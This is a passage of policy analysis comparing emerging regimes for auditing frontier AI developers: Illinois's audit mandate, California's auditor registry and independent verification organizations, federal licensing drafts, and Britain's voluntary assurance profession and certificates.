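NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, told an Illinois House committee in May that the audit requirement was impossible to meet because frontier AI safety auditing had no recognised standards, certified auditors or agreed method. It objected that developers would still face penalties of up to $3 million for failing to produce an audit. The bill included no plan to create the missing standards, auditors or method. NetChoice asked legislators to remove the audit requirement or commission a study first, and to require audits only once these were in place. Two other industry groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, also opposed the bill.

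NetChoice was largely right about the facts but less accurate about the bill. Its testimony objected to a ban on releasing models that pose "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and to a definition of child safety risk, neither of which is in the Act. LegiScan's record shows no House amendments that could have removed them after the testimony.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called the industry's argument weak in *Show Your Work* (2026). It said developers and auditors had until 2028 to prepare, and the law itself would encourage people to develop the missing expertise and standards. It also considered the task modest, because auditors check whether a developer kept its own commitments and don't have to judge whether the model is safe. Anthropic and OpenAI, which will both have to pay for audits, endorsed the bill.

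The Act requires developers to hire an auditor every year from January 2028 but sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until late that year or in 2029. Skadden suggested that developers consider a trial audit before the requirement begins. Trials would also give auditors practice, though developers would not have to publish the results.

The modest scope is a good answer to NetChoice's objection about method, since accountants already check organisations against written commitments. But this works only if the commitments are specific. The NYU centre itself complained about frameworks with phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which a developer cannot break. The Act may encourage companies to promise "appropriate testing" rather than to "test every model for two weeks before release", because a developer can now be fined for breaking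 its framework but not for writing a vague one.

The record is mixed on whether a mandate can create a profession. Malackowski and Malackowski cite the securities laws of the 1930s as a case where Congress built a profession around a required audit. But before Congress acted, accountants already had a title under state law and counted most companies on the New York Stock Exchange as clients. Their better example is Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products. It grew because insurers wanted the tests.

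Waiting for a profession to form by itself is also risky, since few software engineers in Texas wanted a licence that nobody required. Without an audit law, or buyers as interested as the insurers were, someone who trained as an AI auditor in 2026 would have few customers. NetChoice's study would probably find that the infrastructure still did not exist, because there was still too little demand for audits.

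New York City shows that a mandate does not create competent auditors if nobody checks whether the audits happen or are any good. Illinois has solved the problem of checking whether they happen. The state must publish a list of the large developers that have filed their yearly disclosure statements, and these companies are so few and well known that one without an audit would be easy to spot. Developers also pay the state's costs of administering the Act, which should make it harder for Illinois to plead a lack of resources, as New York City did. Illinois has not solved the problem of checking quality, because the state will see only redacted reports and has no specialists whose job is to review them. The NYU centre suggested that the emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. This would cost little and help honest auditors, but it would not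 expose bad ones.

On balance, the mandate seems better than a study, provided Illinois uses the time before 2028 to decide what counts as a competent audit. If it passed the mandate and then did nothing, it would probably get audits on time but learn little from them.

New York State's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers from January 2027, originally included a similar audit requirement, but the signed act has none. The NYU centre reports that legislators dropped the requirement after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. The centre supports audits, so "industry influence" is its interpretation.

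### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord with some of the largest AI companies. The companies are to monitor risks, set up internal controls and have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work. A committee of independent directors is to oversee the assessors' findings and the company's response, much as audit committees do under Sarbanes-Oxley.

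In *Schellman CEO*, published in Fortune that November, Desai (2026) welcomed the commitment but objected that the accord does not define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could keep the promise by hiring a demanding assessor with full access and another by hiring a friendly one for a narrow review, and readers might not be able to tell the two reports apart. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and an independent check on the assessors' work.

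Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and stricter entry rules would keep out some of its competitors. The criticism is still sound, particularly as applied to "auditors or evaluators." An accounting firm could satisfy the accord without testing a model, and a testing laboratory could satisfy it without checking whether managers follow their own procedures.

Desai's example of an assessor to distrust is a firm that helped design the controls it examines. New York City's rules would disqualify that firm if the controls were part of a hiring tool, because they exclude anyone who helped develop the tool. The Illinois Act rules out a financial interest but does not mention earlier work for the developer, so a court would have to decide whether that firm's audit is "independent".

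## California and federal bills: registering and licensing AI auditors

Illinois required audits without settling who could perform them. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires anyone to have an audit. The first, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), bans unregistered people from selling certain AI audits, starting on 1 January 2029. The second, SB 813, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), which developers may hire to assess the risks of their systems.

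California legislators had first tried to require audits, but the requirements dropped out of bills on frontier developers, health-care AI and companion chatbots, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July staff analysis, *SB 813* (2026). The analysis finds a possible reason in a letter opposing AB 1405 from the California Chamber of Commerce, the trade association TechNet and two other industry groups. They wrote that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", and that auditors should be professionals with credentials, standards and legal accountability. The committee's staff concluded that the main obstacle to audits was the lack of rules for auditors, which made the groups' objection an argument for AB 1405.

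### What auditors must register

AB 1405 applies to any audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. For example, California already requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so someone who checked whether a developer followed it would need to register. A laboratory that tests whether a model can help someone make a pathogen probably would not need to register, unless the test was part of checking the developer's controls.

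An earlier version of the Act covered only audits that a state law required. No state law required one, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), so that version would not have covered any audits at first. The signed Act also covers voluntary audits.

To register, an auditor gives the state's Government Operations Agency its business name and contact details, a list of the California laws it audits under, any certifications it holds and a description of its services of up to 500 words. It must also submit a standard operating procedure that lists the standards the auditor applies and explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods, though it may remove trade secrets. The agency publishes these details with a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor. It also issues a registration number, which the auditor must show in its advertising.

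The Act registers auditors rather than licensing them. It does not require the agency to test applicants and gives it no grounds for turning them away, so an incompetent auditor could register. In this respect the registry is much like Britain's register of cafés. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supported the bills, nevertheless describes the bills as creating a state licensing process.

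The firm must make sure that the people it assigns to an audit together have the necessary knowledge. The agency may add its own standards on competence and independence, so it could make the registry stricter without a new law.

In 2025 the agency estimated that running the programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). The Act lets the agency charge fees up to the reasonable cost of running the registry. If 50 registered auditors split the estimated cost equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Few small testing laboratories could afford that, so the state will probably have to pay for much of the programme.

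### What the client receives

At the end of a covered audit, the auditor must give the client a report that includes:

- the scope, objectives and results, with the documents needed to support the results;
- possible remedies for each deficiency, where appropriate;
- whether the client followed its own safety standards, where these were within the audit's scope;
- the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access;
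- a signed and dated statement that the audit complied with the Act.

The list of limitations could be the most useful part of the report. If a developer refused to hand over its test logs, the auditor would have to record the gap. But the auditor only has to give the report to the client, who does not have to publish it or send it to the state.

Auditors must keep the evidence behind their findings for ten years, so an investigator could later check how the auditors reached them. This may be awkward for an auditor who works under both states' laws, because Illinois lets developers stop auditors from keeping documents.

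The agency can investigate when someone reports a violation. It can then remove the auditor from the registry, after giving the auditor a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal, and refer the case to the Attorney General. The Act sets no fines and does not provide for routine inspections. New York City also relied on complaints and received hardly any. In California, a client that receives a lenient report has no reason to complain, and other people may never see the report.

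An auditor's own employees are the people most likely to report its bad work, and the Act forbids firms to silence or punish them for doing so. A coalition that included TechNet called this protection unnecessary because other laws already protect whistleblowers. Those laws may well prevent dismissals, but the registry's complaints channel is new, and without the Act a firm might have tried to keep staff from using it through a confidentiality agreement.

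### What the amendments changed

In April 2025 an Assembly committee tightened the limits on people moving between auditors and their clients (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1405*). Later amendments loosened those limits.

| | Version of July 2025 | Act as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2027 | 2029 |
| Taking a job with the client | Not within 12 months after the audit | Not while working on the audit |
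| Auditing a former employer | Not within 12 months | Not within 12 months, if the old job had a material part in what the audit covers |
| False statements in a report | Explicit ban on knowing, material misrepresentation | No explicit ban |
| Auditing your own work | No specific rule | Banned |

The signed Act lets a tester finish examining a developer's safeguards on a Friday and apply for a job there on Monday. The 2025 version might not have, but its wording was unclear. It barred the enrolled auditor from taking the job, and the enrolled auditor would often have been a firm rather than a person. The signed Act is clearer because it applies the rule to individuals, but the ban ends when they finish working on the audit. A tester who hopes to join the developer can still go easy on the developer and wait a few days before applying.

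The 12-month ban might have discouraged good researchers from auditing, but legislators could have limited it to the people who led an audit instead of removing it for everyone.

The new ban on auditing your own work partly makes up for this. An auditor may not examine a system or control that it designed, built or operated for the client. Arthur Andersen's advice on Enron's partnerships would probably have broken such a rule.

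### Accountants can follow their own rules

Certified public accountants (CPAs) and their firms must register like other AI auditors. But the Act treats them as meeting its requirements on report contents and independence if they follow California's accountancy law, the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the AICPA's attestation standards, which govern signed opinions on whether a claim meets stated criteria. Their reports must still cover the subjects the Act requires.

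These terms cover everyone who works for an accounting firm with a state permit. A machine-learning engineer at such a firm would follow the AICPA's independence rules, while an engineer doing the same audit at a testing laboratory would follow the Act's. The difference could grow, because the list of requirements that accountants are treated as meeting includes any independence standards the agency adds later. If the agency brought back the 12-month job ban, the ban would bind the laboratory but apparently not the accounting firm.

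The agency also handles complaints about accountants differently. If it decides that an accountant has broken the Act, it must notify the accountant and the California Board of Accountancy, which licenses accountants. The board then investigates under its own procedures and reports the outcome to the agency. It is unclear whether the agency could remove the accountant from the registry if the board decided to do nothing.

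Accountants aren't necessarily regulated more lightly than laboratories. The board can revoke an accountant's licence, which would end most of the accountant's work, while a laboratory that lost its registration could keep testing models, since that work is probably outside the Act. But the board's experience is in accountancy, and it may struggle to recognise a careless audit of an AI developer.

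The board had opposed the bill in 2025, warning of "inconsistencies in who can perform the audits" and overlapping regulation. CalMatters' *California Board of Accountancy* lists the board's last recorded position as opposed, under the bill's earlier title. The signed Act reduces the overlap by sending complaints about accountants to the board, but it makes the inconsistency worse because two auditors of the same developer can now work under different rules.

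In Abbott's terms, accountants have won legal recognition but not control, since anyone else may also register. Two of his settlements now look possible. Divided labour, with accountants and laboratories splitting the work, would fit SB 813, which allows an IVO to assess the risks of models without doing any compliance audits. Subordination, with testers working under an accounting firm, would fit AB 1405, because its terms for accountants also cover the firm's other staff. Developers will influence which settlement prevails through the contracts they offer. A developer that wants one firm to handle everything will probably turn to a large accounting firm.

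### The case for accountants, and the case against

The AICPA (2025) argued in a letter to the White House that assurance takes two kinds of expertise, knowledge of the subject and skill in gathering evidence and reporting on it, and that CPAs have long had the second. When they lack knowledge of the subject, their standards require them to bring in specialists, as they do with actuaries and computer-security experts. CPAs can also lose their licence, must follow a code of conduct, and undergo an outside review of their work every three years.

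The most persuasive part of the letter concerns criteria. Under the attestation standards, an accountant may judge a claim only against criteria that are relevant, objective, complete and measurable, meaning that they allow reasonably consistent measurements. Suppose a developer asks for an opinion on two promises in its safety framework:

1. "We will run our biology test on every new model before release and keep the results."
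2. "We will not release models that give meaningful help to a novice."

An accountant can check the first claim against the test logs. The second would fail the measurability test unless the developer defined "meaningful help", because two careful accountants could reach opposite conclusions. An accountant following the standards would have to ask for a definition or refuse to give an opinion. AB 1405 requires other auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only where suitable ones exist, so they have more freedom to improvise.

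*Building Trust in Emerging Systems* (2026), a lobbying sheet from CalCPA, California's association of CPAs, called the profession's system "plug-and-play" but also said that AI criteria and methods were still developing and warned against moving too quickly. The system for running an audit may be ready, but it is of limited use while accountants lack measurable criteria.

*A new frontier*, an article in the AICPA's *Journal of Accountancy*, is more open about the gaps. It quotes Danielle Supkis Cheek, an executive at an audit-software company, who describes a "scope negotiation" before an examination, in which the AI company considers which risks it wants to address. This later helps determine the criteria, so the client can influence the test it has to pass. An EY partner in the same article wants accountants and IT professionals to work in pairs, which would be sensible but would depend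 on hiring people who are scarce and in demand elsewhere.

Accounting Today's opinion piece *The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked* answers the complaint that AI changes too fast to audit. It argues that an AI auditor could check a developer's controls, just as a bank's auditor checks the controls that process transactions instead of examining every transaction. The comparison only partly holds, because a bank's auditor can also recalculate a sample of transactions to see whether the controls produced the right figures. By contrast, an AI developer could run every test it promised, record the results perfectly and still release a dangerous model that the tests failed to catch. The article also admits that developers keep their models' weights and training data secret, and that an accountant denied such records would have to decline to give an opinion.

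The review every three years also provides limited reassurance, since none of the largest firms failed the profession's similar reviews before 2002. The PCAOB's inspectors are stricter, but they examine audits of listed companies' accounts, not a CPA's report on an AI developer's controls.

CalCPA asked legislators not to allow providers without standards and oversight comparable to those of CPAs. This would exclude most of the organisations that now test frontier models, including some that know far more about the subject than any accounting firm. The request fits Larson's account of how professions seek to control their markets. California rejected it and kept the registry open to everyone, which seems right while nobody knows which skills matter most.

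### SB 813 and the value of a certificate

SB 813 was a very different bill in March 2025, when it would have given a developer immunity from civil lawsuits over harm from a model if a private body designated by the Attorney General had certified the model, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* describes these bodies as financially independent organisations with three-year terms, and warns legislators against deciding too early who should certify developers. By May the immunity had been reduced to a rebuttable presumption, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025). A court would have assumed that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

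Under the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a standard the state has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The developer can show the audit to a jury, and the injured person can argue that it was superficial.

These changes greatly reduced what an assessment is worth to a developer. Suppose a developer has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing a lawsuit that would cost it $100 million. Full immunity would save it an expected $10 million a year, and a presumption that halved the chance of losing would save $5 million. If showing the jury an audit cut the chance only to 9 per cent, the audit would save $1 million, which might not cover its cost.

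Immunity would also have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. Under the first version of SB 813, a certificate like the one Poly Implant Prothèse held for its breast implants might have blocked the victims' claims, unless the courts made an exception for fraud.

Removing the protection was therefore the right decision, but it left developers with little reason to hire an IVO. TechNet had already complained in January 2026 that the bill lacked "clear incentives", according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Software engineers in Texas ignored a licence that nobody required, and AI developers could likewise ignore IVOs. The most likely customers may be the companies that signed the White House accord in September, because they promised outside assessments and could use a state designation to show that their assessor was competent.

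### Who can become an IVO

Under SB 813, the Government Operations Agency must consider at least four things about an applicant:

- its ability to assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable metrics and methods;
- the technical expertise of the people it employs or engages;
- its handling of conflicts of interest;
- its independence from the company it assesses.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation over problems such as misleading reports, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO reports its methods and any relevant funding changes to the agency and the legislature once a year, but does not have to report its findings.

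This is a form of accreditation and reserves no work for IVOs. The first criterion will be difficult to write. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. An agency that cannot tell a good test from a bad one will probably rely on things it can count, such as staff with doctorates or years in business.

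An IVO may take payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates". As in Illinois, the fee must not depend on the result, but the company can still hire a different IVO next time. A market rate may also not cover the cost of honest work, as happened with the old audits in Gujarat. The agency could collect data on fees and treat very low fees as a warning sign.

### The commission that disappeared

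For much of 2026, SB 813 proposed a California AI Standards and Safety Commission. Under the January version, the commission would have designated the IVOs, which could have adopted their own regulations. By June, the bill called for a seven-member commission that would write two levels of standards, one for meeting state law and a stricter one for systems that substantially exceeded its requirements.

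Two seats would have gone to AI businesses and one each to an AI safety academic, civil society, workers, the president of the Board of Accountancy and the Attorney General. Accountants would have had as many seats as AI safety researchers. In July the committee proposed giving the Board of Accountancy president's seat to a practising accountant with experience of AI assurance.

The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other use of AI. It said established standards organisations draw on thousands of experts over many years. It also asked whether the commission's standards would go through the state's normal rule-making process, with public comment and court review. TechNet worried about conflicting state rules. Ohio was considering its own IVO bill, Connecticut was considering a pilot programme, and California was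 negotiating separate audit rules for companion chatbots.

Supporters answered that writing technical requirements into a statute would be worse. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued that such requirements could be out of date before they took effect, while a standing commission could revise them. In a letter for the philanthropic investor Omidyar Network, Deb (2026) described how the state would set the goals and independent experts would check whether systems met them.

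Fathom, the bill's sponsor, compared IVOs to the organisations behind American accounting standards, federal cybersecurity frameworks and LEED, a rating for green buildings. The first two comparisons are weak because those organisations write standards and don't charge companies for certification. LEED is closer, but overrating a building does much less harm than giving a dangerous model a good report.

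The signed Act has no commission or levels of standards. Instead, the Government Operations Agency will convene working groups, which involves more people and so partly meets the Chamber's objection. The agency should limit duplication by following existing audit standards where practicable and accepting reports that companies have prepared for similar requirements. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the Act as a voluntary and flexible framework. The Senate approved the final version 37–0, after a 31–7 vote on an earlier one.

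Accountants lost their seat and their place on the list of groups for the agency to consult, although the agency must still consider standards from auditing organisations. The working groups have to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know things nobody else does, but their employers will be among the companies that IVOs assess. The agency need only consult consumer and labour groups "as appropriate", so it will have to work to keep the companies from dominating.

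### Licensing proposals in Washington and Virginia

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which came much closer to real licensing. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, review their audits, and suspend or revoke licences.

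Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records and access to staff. The IVO would check whether the developer complied with the law and whether its safety framework was adequate, so an undemanding framework that could pass the Illinois audit could fail this one. The centre could refer cases to the Attorney General.

The draft leaves the auditor dependent on fees from the developer it examines, as the PCAOB system does, but gives the supervisor more means of oversight than either state does. It also requires enough licensed IVOs. If the centre approved only three in the first year, each would have to examine several developers twice a year, which could cause delays like those that followed Europe's stricter rules for medical devices.

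The same month, Anthropic, which would be one of the audited companies, proposed its own rules. A developer would have to engage an outside evaluator with no financial interest in it and show that evaluator the unredacted risk report. The evaluator would then publish a review and could openly criticise the developer. Anthropic also suggested that the government explore licensing evaluators and provide public or pooled money for their work, so that no evaluator depended on one developer. Pooled payment was part of the system that worked in Gujarat, and adding it would improve the federal draft. Anthropic's proposal, as the committee described it, does not specify who would choose the evaluator.

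Trahan later proposed a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. It would leave stronger state laws in place, so California's registry could continue. Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026, although Newsom called for national rules when he signed the California laws, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

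A 2026 Virginia law, HB 797, requires the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend legislation to license them through an existing or new agency. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. The study could be more useful if the commission asked what a licence holder should have to demonstrate, since California has left that question to its agency and Congress's draft leaves it to the federal centre.

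### A year of audits before the registry

California's criteria for IVOs are due on 1 January 2028, the day the Illinois duty to hire an auditor begins. If the agency takes until then, no IVO will exist when developers choose their first auditors. A developer could still cite a designation made later in 2028 as evidence that its auditor has the "demonstrated competence" Illinois requires.

The ban on unregistered auditors starts a year after that. An auditor who checks a developer's framework against both states' laws will not have to register in 2028 but probably will have to from 2029. However, AB 1405 also provides that it does not impede or delay audits required by laws that took effect before it, so a developer's lawyers could argue that the Illinois audits are exempt altogether.

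The agency does not have to wait until 2029 to open the registry. If the registry opened early and auditors signed up voluntarily, developers looking for an auditor in 2028 could at least compare the methods and standards each one said it used.

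## Britain: a profession built by chartered bodies and private certificates

Britain does not require AI audits and lets anyone sell them. The government has asked existing professional bodies to build an AI assurance profession with voluntary membership, rather than passing a law like those in Illinois or California. Private organisations already sell certificates for auditors and for the companies they audit, and some of these schemes have advanced faster than the government's plan.

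### What the government found

In its roadmap of September 2025, the UK government counted more than 524 companies selling AI assurance in Britain. They employed about 12,500 people and in 2024 contributed £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is the value of what an industry produces minus what it buys in. The government thought this could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if it removed the barriers to using AI. That would be a nearly 19-fold increase, or growth of about 30 per cent a year for 11 years. When the government announced its AI assurance consortium in June 2026, Sue Daley of techUK, the technology industry's trade association, spoke of only six-fold growth over a decade.

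Independent firms make up only a small part of this market, and the government identified four problems that hold them back.

The most basic problem was quality, because buyers could not tell how good AI assurance services were. The government cited research suggesting that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Several organisations sold certificates for AI assurers, but the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) had not accredited any of them.

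Firms also struggled to find staff with the right skills. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found that governance auditors need stronger leadership and strategy skills, while technical auditors need deeper knowledge of complex AI systems. Most firms trained their own auditors because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use. A practitioner quoted in *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, an article from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), said there was "no university course for this."

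Assurance providers also struggled to get information from clients, who often withheld training data or documents to protect commercial secrets, and sometimes because they did not realise how risky their systems were. But a client that hands over everything takes an unnecessary security risk. One technical remedy is a secure environment where outsiders can evaluate a model without exposing confidential material. The government's AI Security Institute has piloted this approach with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit.

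The last problem was funding innovation, since new AI abilities need new tests and investors had little reason to pay for them. The government promised an £11 million fund, about 1 per cent of the market's yearly value, with a first round planned for spring 2026. In September 2026, techUK's *One year on* (2026) still described the fund as opening for applications.

### Why the government started with people

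Suppose a firm tests banks' lending models for bias. The government considered three ways to show customers that its work is good:

- Professional certification or registration, where the individual tester passes an assessment or joins a register.
- Process certification, where a certifier checks the firm's method of testing for bias and gives that method a quality mark.
- Accreditation, where UKAS checks that the firm as a whole is competent and impartial.

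The government cited cybersecurity as a warning about process certification. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme that certifies the security of computer products, approval took six months to a year on average, according to a 2021 survey, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. AI assurers also adapt their methods to each client, so a firm might need several certificates for one job. A certified method would be awkward to update, and a quality mark could lead people to think experts agreed on the method when they did not.

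Accreditation had a different weakness. Assurance firms do such varied work that one set of requirements for all of them would be hard to write, and UKAS had few standards to check them against.

Cybersecurity was also the model for certifying people. The UK Cyber Security Council has written a standard for assessing practitioners' competence and commitment, with separate specialisms, so that employers can tell who is qualified for what. The government wanted something similar for AI assurance, beginning with auditors because their work was relatively mature. It thought a regulated body with a compulsory standard would be premature.

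Examiners also need agreed methods, which weakens the case for starting with people. The government therefore postponed the examination and asked first for a code of ethics and a description of the skills.

### The consortium

The government launched its AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the chartered institute for IT professionals, leads it. Emma McGuigan, a technologist, is the chair, and Sharron Gunn, BCS's chief executive, is the vice-chair. The other founding organisations are UKAS; BSI, the national standards body; the National Physical Laboratory, which is responsible for measurement standards; the Chartered Quality Institute; and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. Two independent experts complete the core group.

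BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* divides the work into five strands, each with something to deliver in the first year.

| Strand | Due in the first year |
|---|---|
| Skills | A framework of the skills and knowledge assurers need |
| Ethics and registration | A voluntary code and a process for registering |
| Access to information | Requirements for different kinds of assurance work |
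| Data standards and foreign rules | Recommendations on standards and on matching other countries' frameworks |
| Building the profession | A vision paper and recommendations on future professionalisation |

According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), BCS leads on professionalisation, the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute are central to the work on measurement, and techUK runs an advisory group of companies that build, buy and use AI.

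By late September 2026, the code, the skills framework and the work on access were still in progress, and techUK still listed the lack of a professional body and an agreed skills framework among the sector's problems. Neither the roadmap nor BCS's outline gives a date for certification. The fifth strand still has to consider whether to certify people or only register them, so an examination looks unlikely before the second half of 2027.

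The consortium has an initial term of one year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. Six weeks after the launch, the prime minister merged the department that had convened the consortium with the trade department, as Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) reported. The merger may not affect the consortium, but a voluntary project with a one-year term depends heavily on officials' continued interest.

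Some consortium members will gain from its decisions. BCS had called for registration of AI assurance professionals before the roadmap came out, and said in *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance* that its recommendations "feature throughout" the roadmap. It already registers IT professionals, so it would be an obvious home for the new register. BSI sells AI certification, and UKAS charges for accrediting certifiers. Groves and colleagues had found the same problem in their interviews, where many people thought their own organisation was best placed to certify assurers. Interviewees generally wanted government or a national accreditation scheme to back any certificate, and without a trusted body, groups with other priorities could take over the field. It helps that the consortium includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, where Groves works, because the institute sells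 no certificates.

No accountancy body is among the core members, although Gunn is a chartered accountant. Accountants won their own terms in California's law on AI auditors, but in Britain the accountants' institute, ICAEW, has so far welcomed the roadmap without becoming a core member. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* quotes its head of technology policy saying that the roadmap's focus on independence, competence and ethics matches the institute's own code.

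The consortium has not settled who would discipline a registered assurer. Two people Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted regulators to act against those who broke professional rules. British actuaries kept their own code after the Morris Review and accepted an outside overseer, but the consortium's published plans don't include one. The worst penalty would presumably be removal from the register, which is voluntary.

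The work on access to information has a similar limit. It could give assurers a standard list of what to request when they negotiate a contract, but a client could still refuse. Illinois, by contrast, requires developers to give the auditor what it reasonably needs.

### The certificates on sale

Most of the certificates now on sale are for companies or for individual auditors. UKAS accredits some of the organisations that issue them.

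| Credential | Who holds it | What the examiner checks | Accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A company | Its system for managing AI | UKAS and its foreign counterparts accredit certifiers |
| PECB's ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor | A person | Ability to audit such a system | UKAS, since August 2026 |
| ISACA's AI audit certificate | An experienced auditor | AI governance, AI operations and audit techniques | None from UKAS as of September 2025 |
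| Certificates or training from ForHumanity, BABL AI and the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors | A person | Each organisation's own programme | None from UKAS as of September 2025 |

No British law requires any of them, and neither does California's registry.

ISO/IEC 42001 has the most developed system behind it. A company must have policies, risk assessments, a full inventory of its uses of AI, and controls for matters such as transparency and incidents, according to slides from ICAEW (2025). The standard lets companies vary widely in how well they do these things. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could meet some of the criteria with very little effort or an enormous amount.

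ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. According to AIQI's *ISO/IEC 42006 Course*, it adds AI requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, covering impartiality, the competence of the audit team, how long an audit should take and how to run it. The rule on time is valuable because certifiers compete on price, and the easiest way to cut the price is to spend fewer days on the audit. But assessors still compare the company with ISO/IEC 42001, so a better audit cannot make up for a standard that a company can meet with little effort.

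BSI (2025) announced the first UKAS accreditation to certify against ISO/IEC 42001 on 17 November 2025, less than three months after the government had called the market too immature to get the full benefit of accreditation. UKAS's pilot had seven certifiers in its first group, including the American firm Schellman, and 12 more in its second. The pilot has finished, but UKAS still takes applications. Certifiers can hold accreditations from several countries. By March 2026, BSI (2026) had one each from Britain, the Netherlands and the United States.

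Accredited certificates for individuals followed on 18 August 2026, when UKAS approved two run by the training and certification company PECB. One is for people who set up AI management systems and the other, Lead Auditor, is for people who audit them. PECB (2026) misleadingly described these as certificates for people "implementing and auditing AI systems". A Lead Auditor has shown that they can audit a company's policies and records against ISO/IEC 42001, which does not require being able to test a model. So the first British accreditation for AI auditors covers the work that Abbott's theory suggests clerks could most easily take over using checklists.

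The other personal certificates differ in who can earn them. ISACA's is open only to people who already hold an established audit qualification, such as its own certificate for information-systems auditors, so it treats AI as a specialism for existing auditors, much as the accountants do. Newcomers can start with ForHumanity, a non-profit, or BABL AI, the firm Brown runs, which train and certify people through their own programmes. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors also offers training. The UK government found that such courses, together with others in privacy and cybersecurity, might teach some of the skills an AI auditor needs but did not provide a clear route into the job.

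### Do more certificates help?

The number of AI certificates keeps growing. In November 2026 the German certifier TÜV SÜD launched AI Essentials, a programme for organisations that want to show they use AI responsibly (Hackett, 2026, *TÜV SÜD launches AI Essentials programme for responsible AI use assurance*). ABC, which audits British media companies' figures, now has an ethical AI certificate for media and advertising firms.

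Critics of voluntary credentials have a strong argument that buyers may not reward the rigorous ones. When the law reserves a task, it has to specify who may do it, as American pension law does with enrolled actuaries. When no credential is required, any organisation can issue one, and buyers have to judge its quality themselves. If ten certificates are on sale and only two demand real skill, buyers who can't tell which two will give all ten the same small amount of credit. An issuer with a hard examination then gains nothing from its difficulty and loses candidates to easier rivals. An interviewee with a stake in certification told Groves and colleagues that some certificates imply real capability and some "just look nice", and that it was hard to tell them apart.

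Another interviewee pointed out that many experienced people don't need another certificate. If they don't apply, a certificate could come to mark its holder as a beginner.

At a conference in September 2026, BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, said that four in five of its members wanted recognised ethical training or certification in AI (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*). These are people who would hold the credential, and the survey does not show that anyone would pay more to hire them. Logan compared assurers to doctors, lawyers, architects and engineers. Engineers are a closer comparison than doctors, who must register by law, because "chartered engineer" is a voluntary title in Britain. Few software engineers sought it.

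### Buyers and insurers

The usual reply is that buyers can create demand without a law. techUK reports that investors now ask for evidence of assurance before they invest, that insurers consider it when deciding what to cover, and that purchasing departments are starting to write AI governance into contracts. It gives no figures, and its members include firms that sell assurance. Some support comes from a network of investors, which has published draft guidance recommending ISO/IEC 42001 to the companies its members invest in, according to the *695th Lord Mayor's Ethical AI Initiative*, a page about AI ethics courses that began in London's financial sector.

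The state could be the most important buyer. BCS wants every public-sector technology job, including contractors' jobs, to require professional registration. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) suggests that the AI Security Institute help set requirements for firms that assure AI in critical national infrastructure, such as power and water. UKAS would certify the firms that met them, giving departments a list to buy from and helping the firms win private clients. The paper acknowledges that this would take the institute beyond its present research role and would need a political decision.

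A condition in government contracts works like a reserved task within one part of the market, and ministers can impose or drop it without an Act of Parliament. A firm that trained 20 people for this work would therefore risk ministers dropping the condition at the next spending review.

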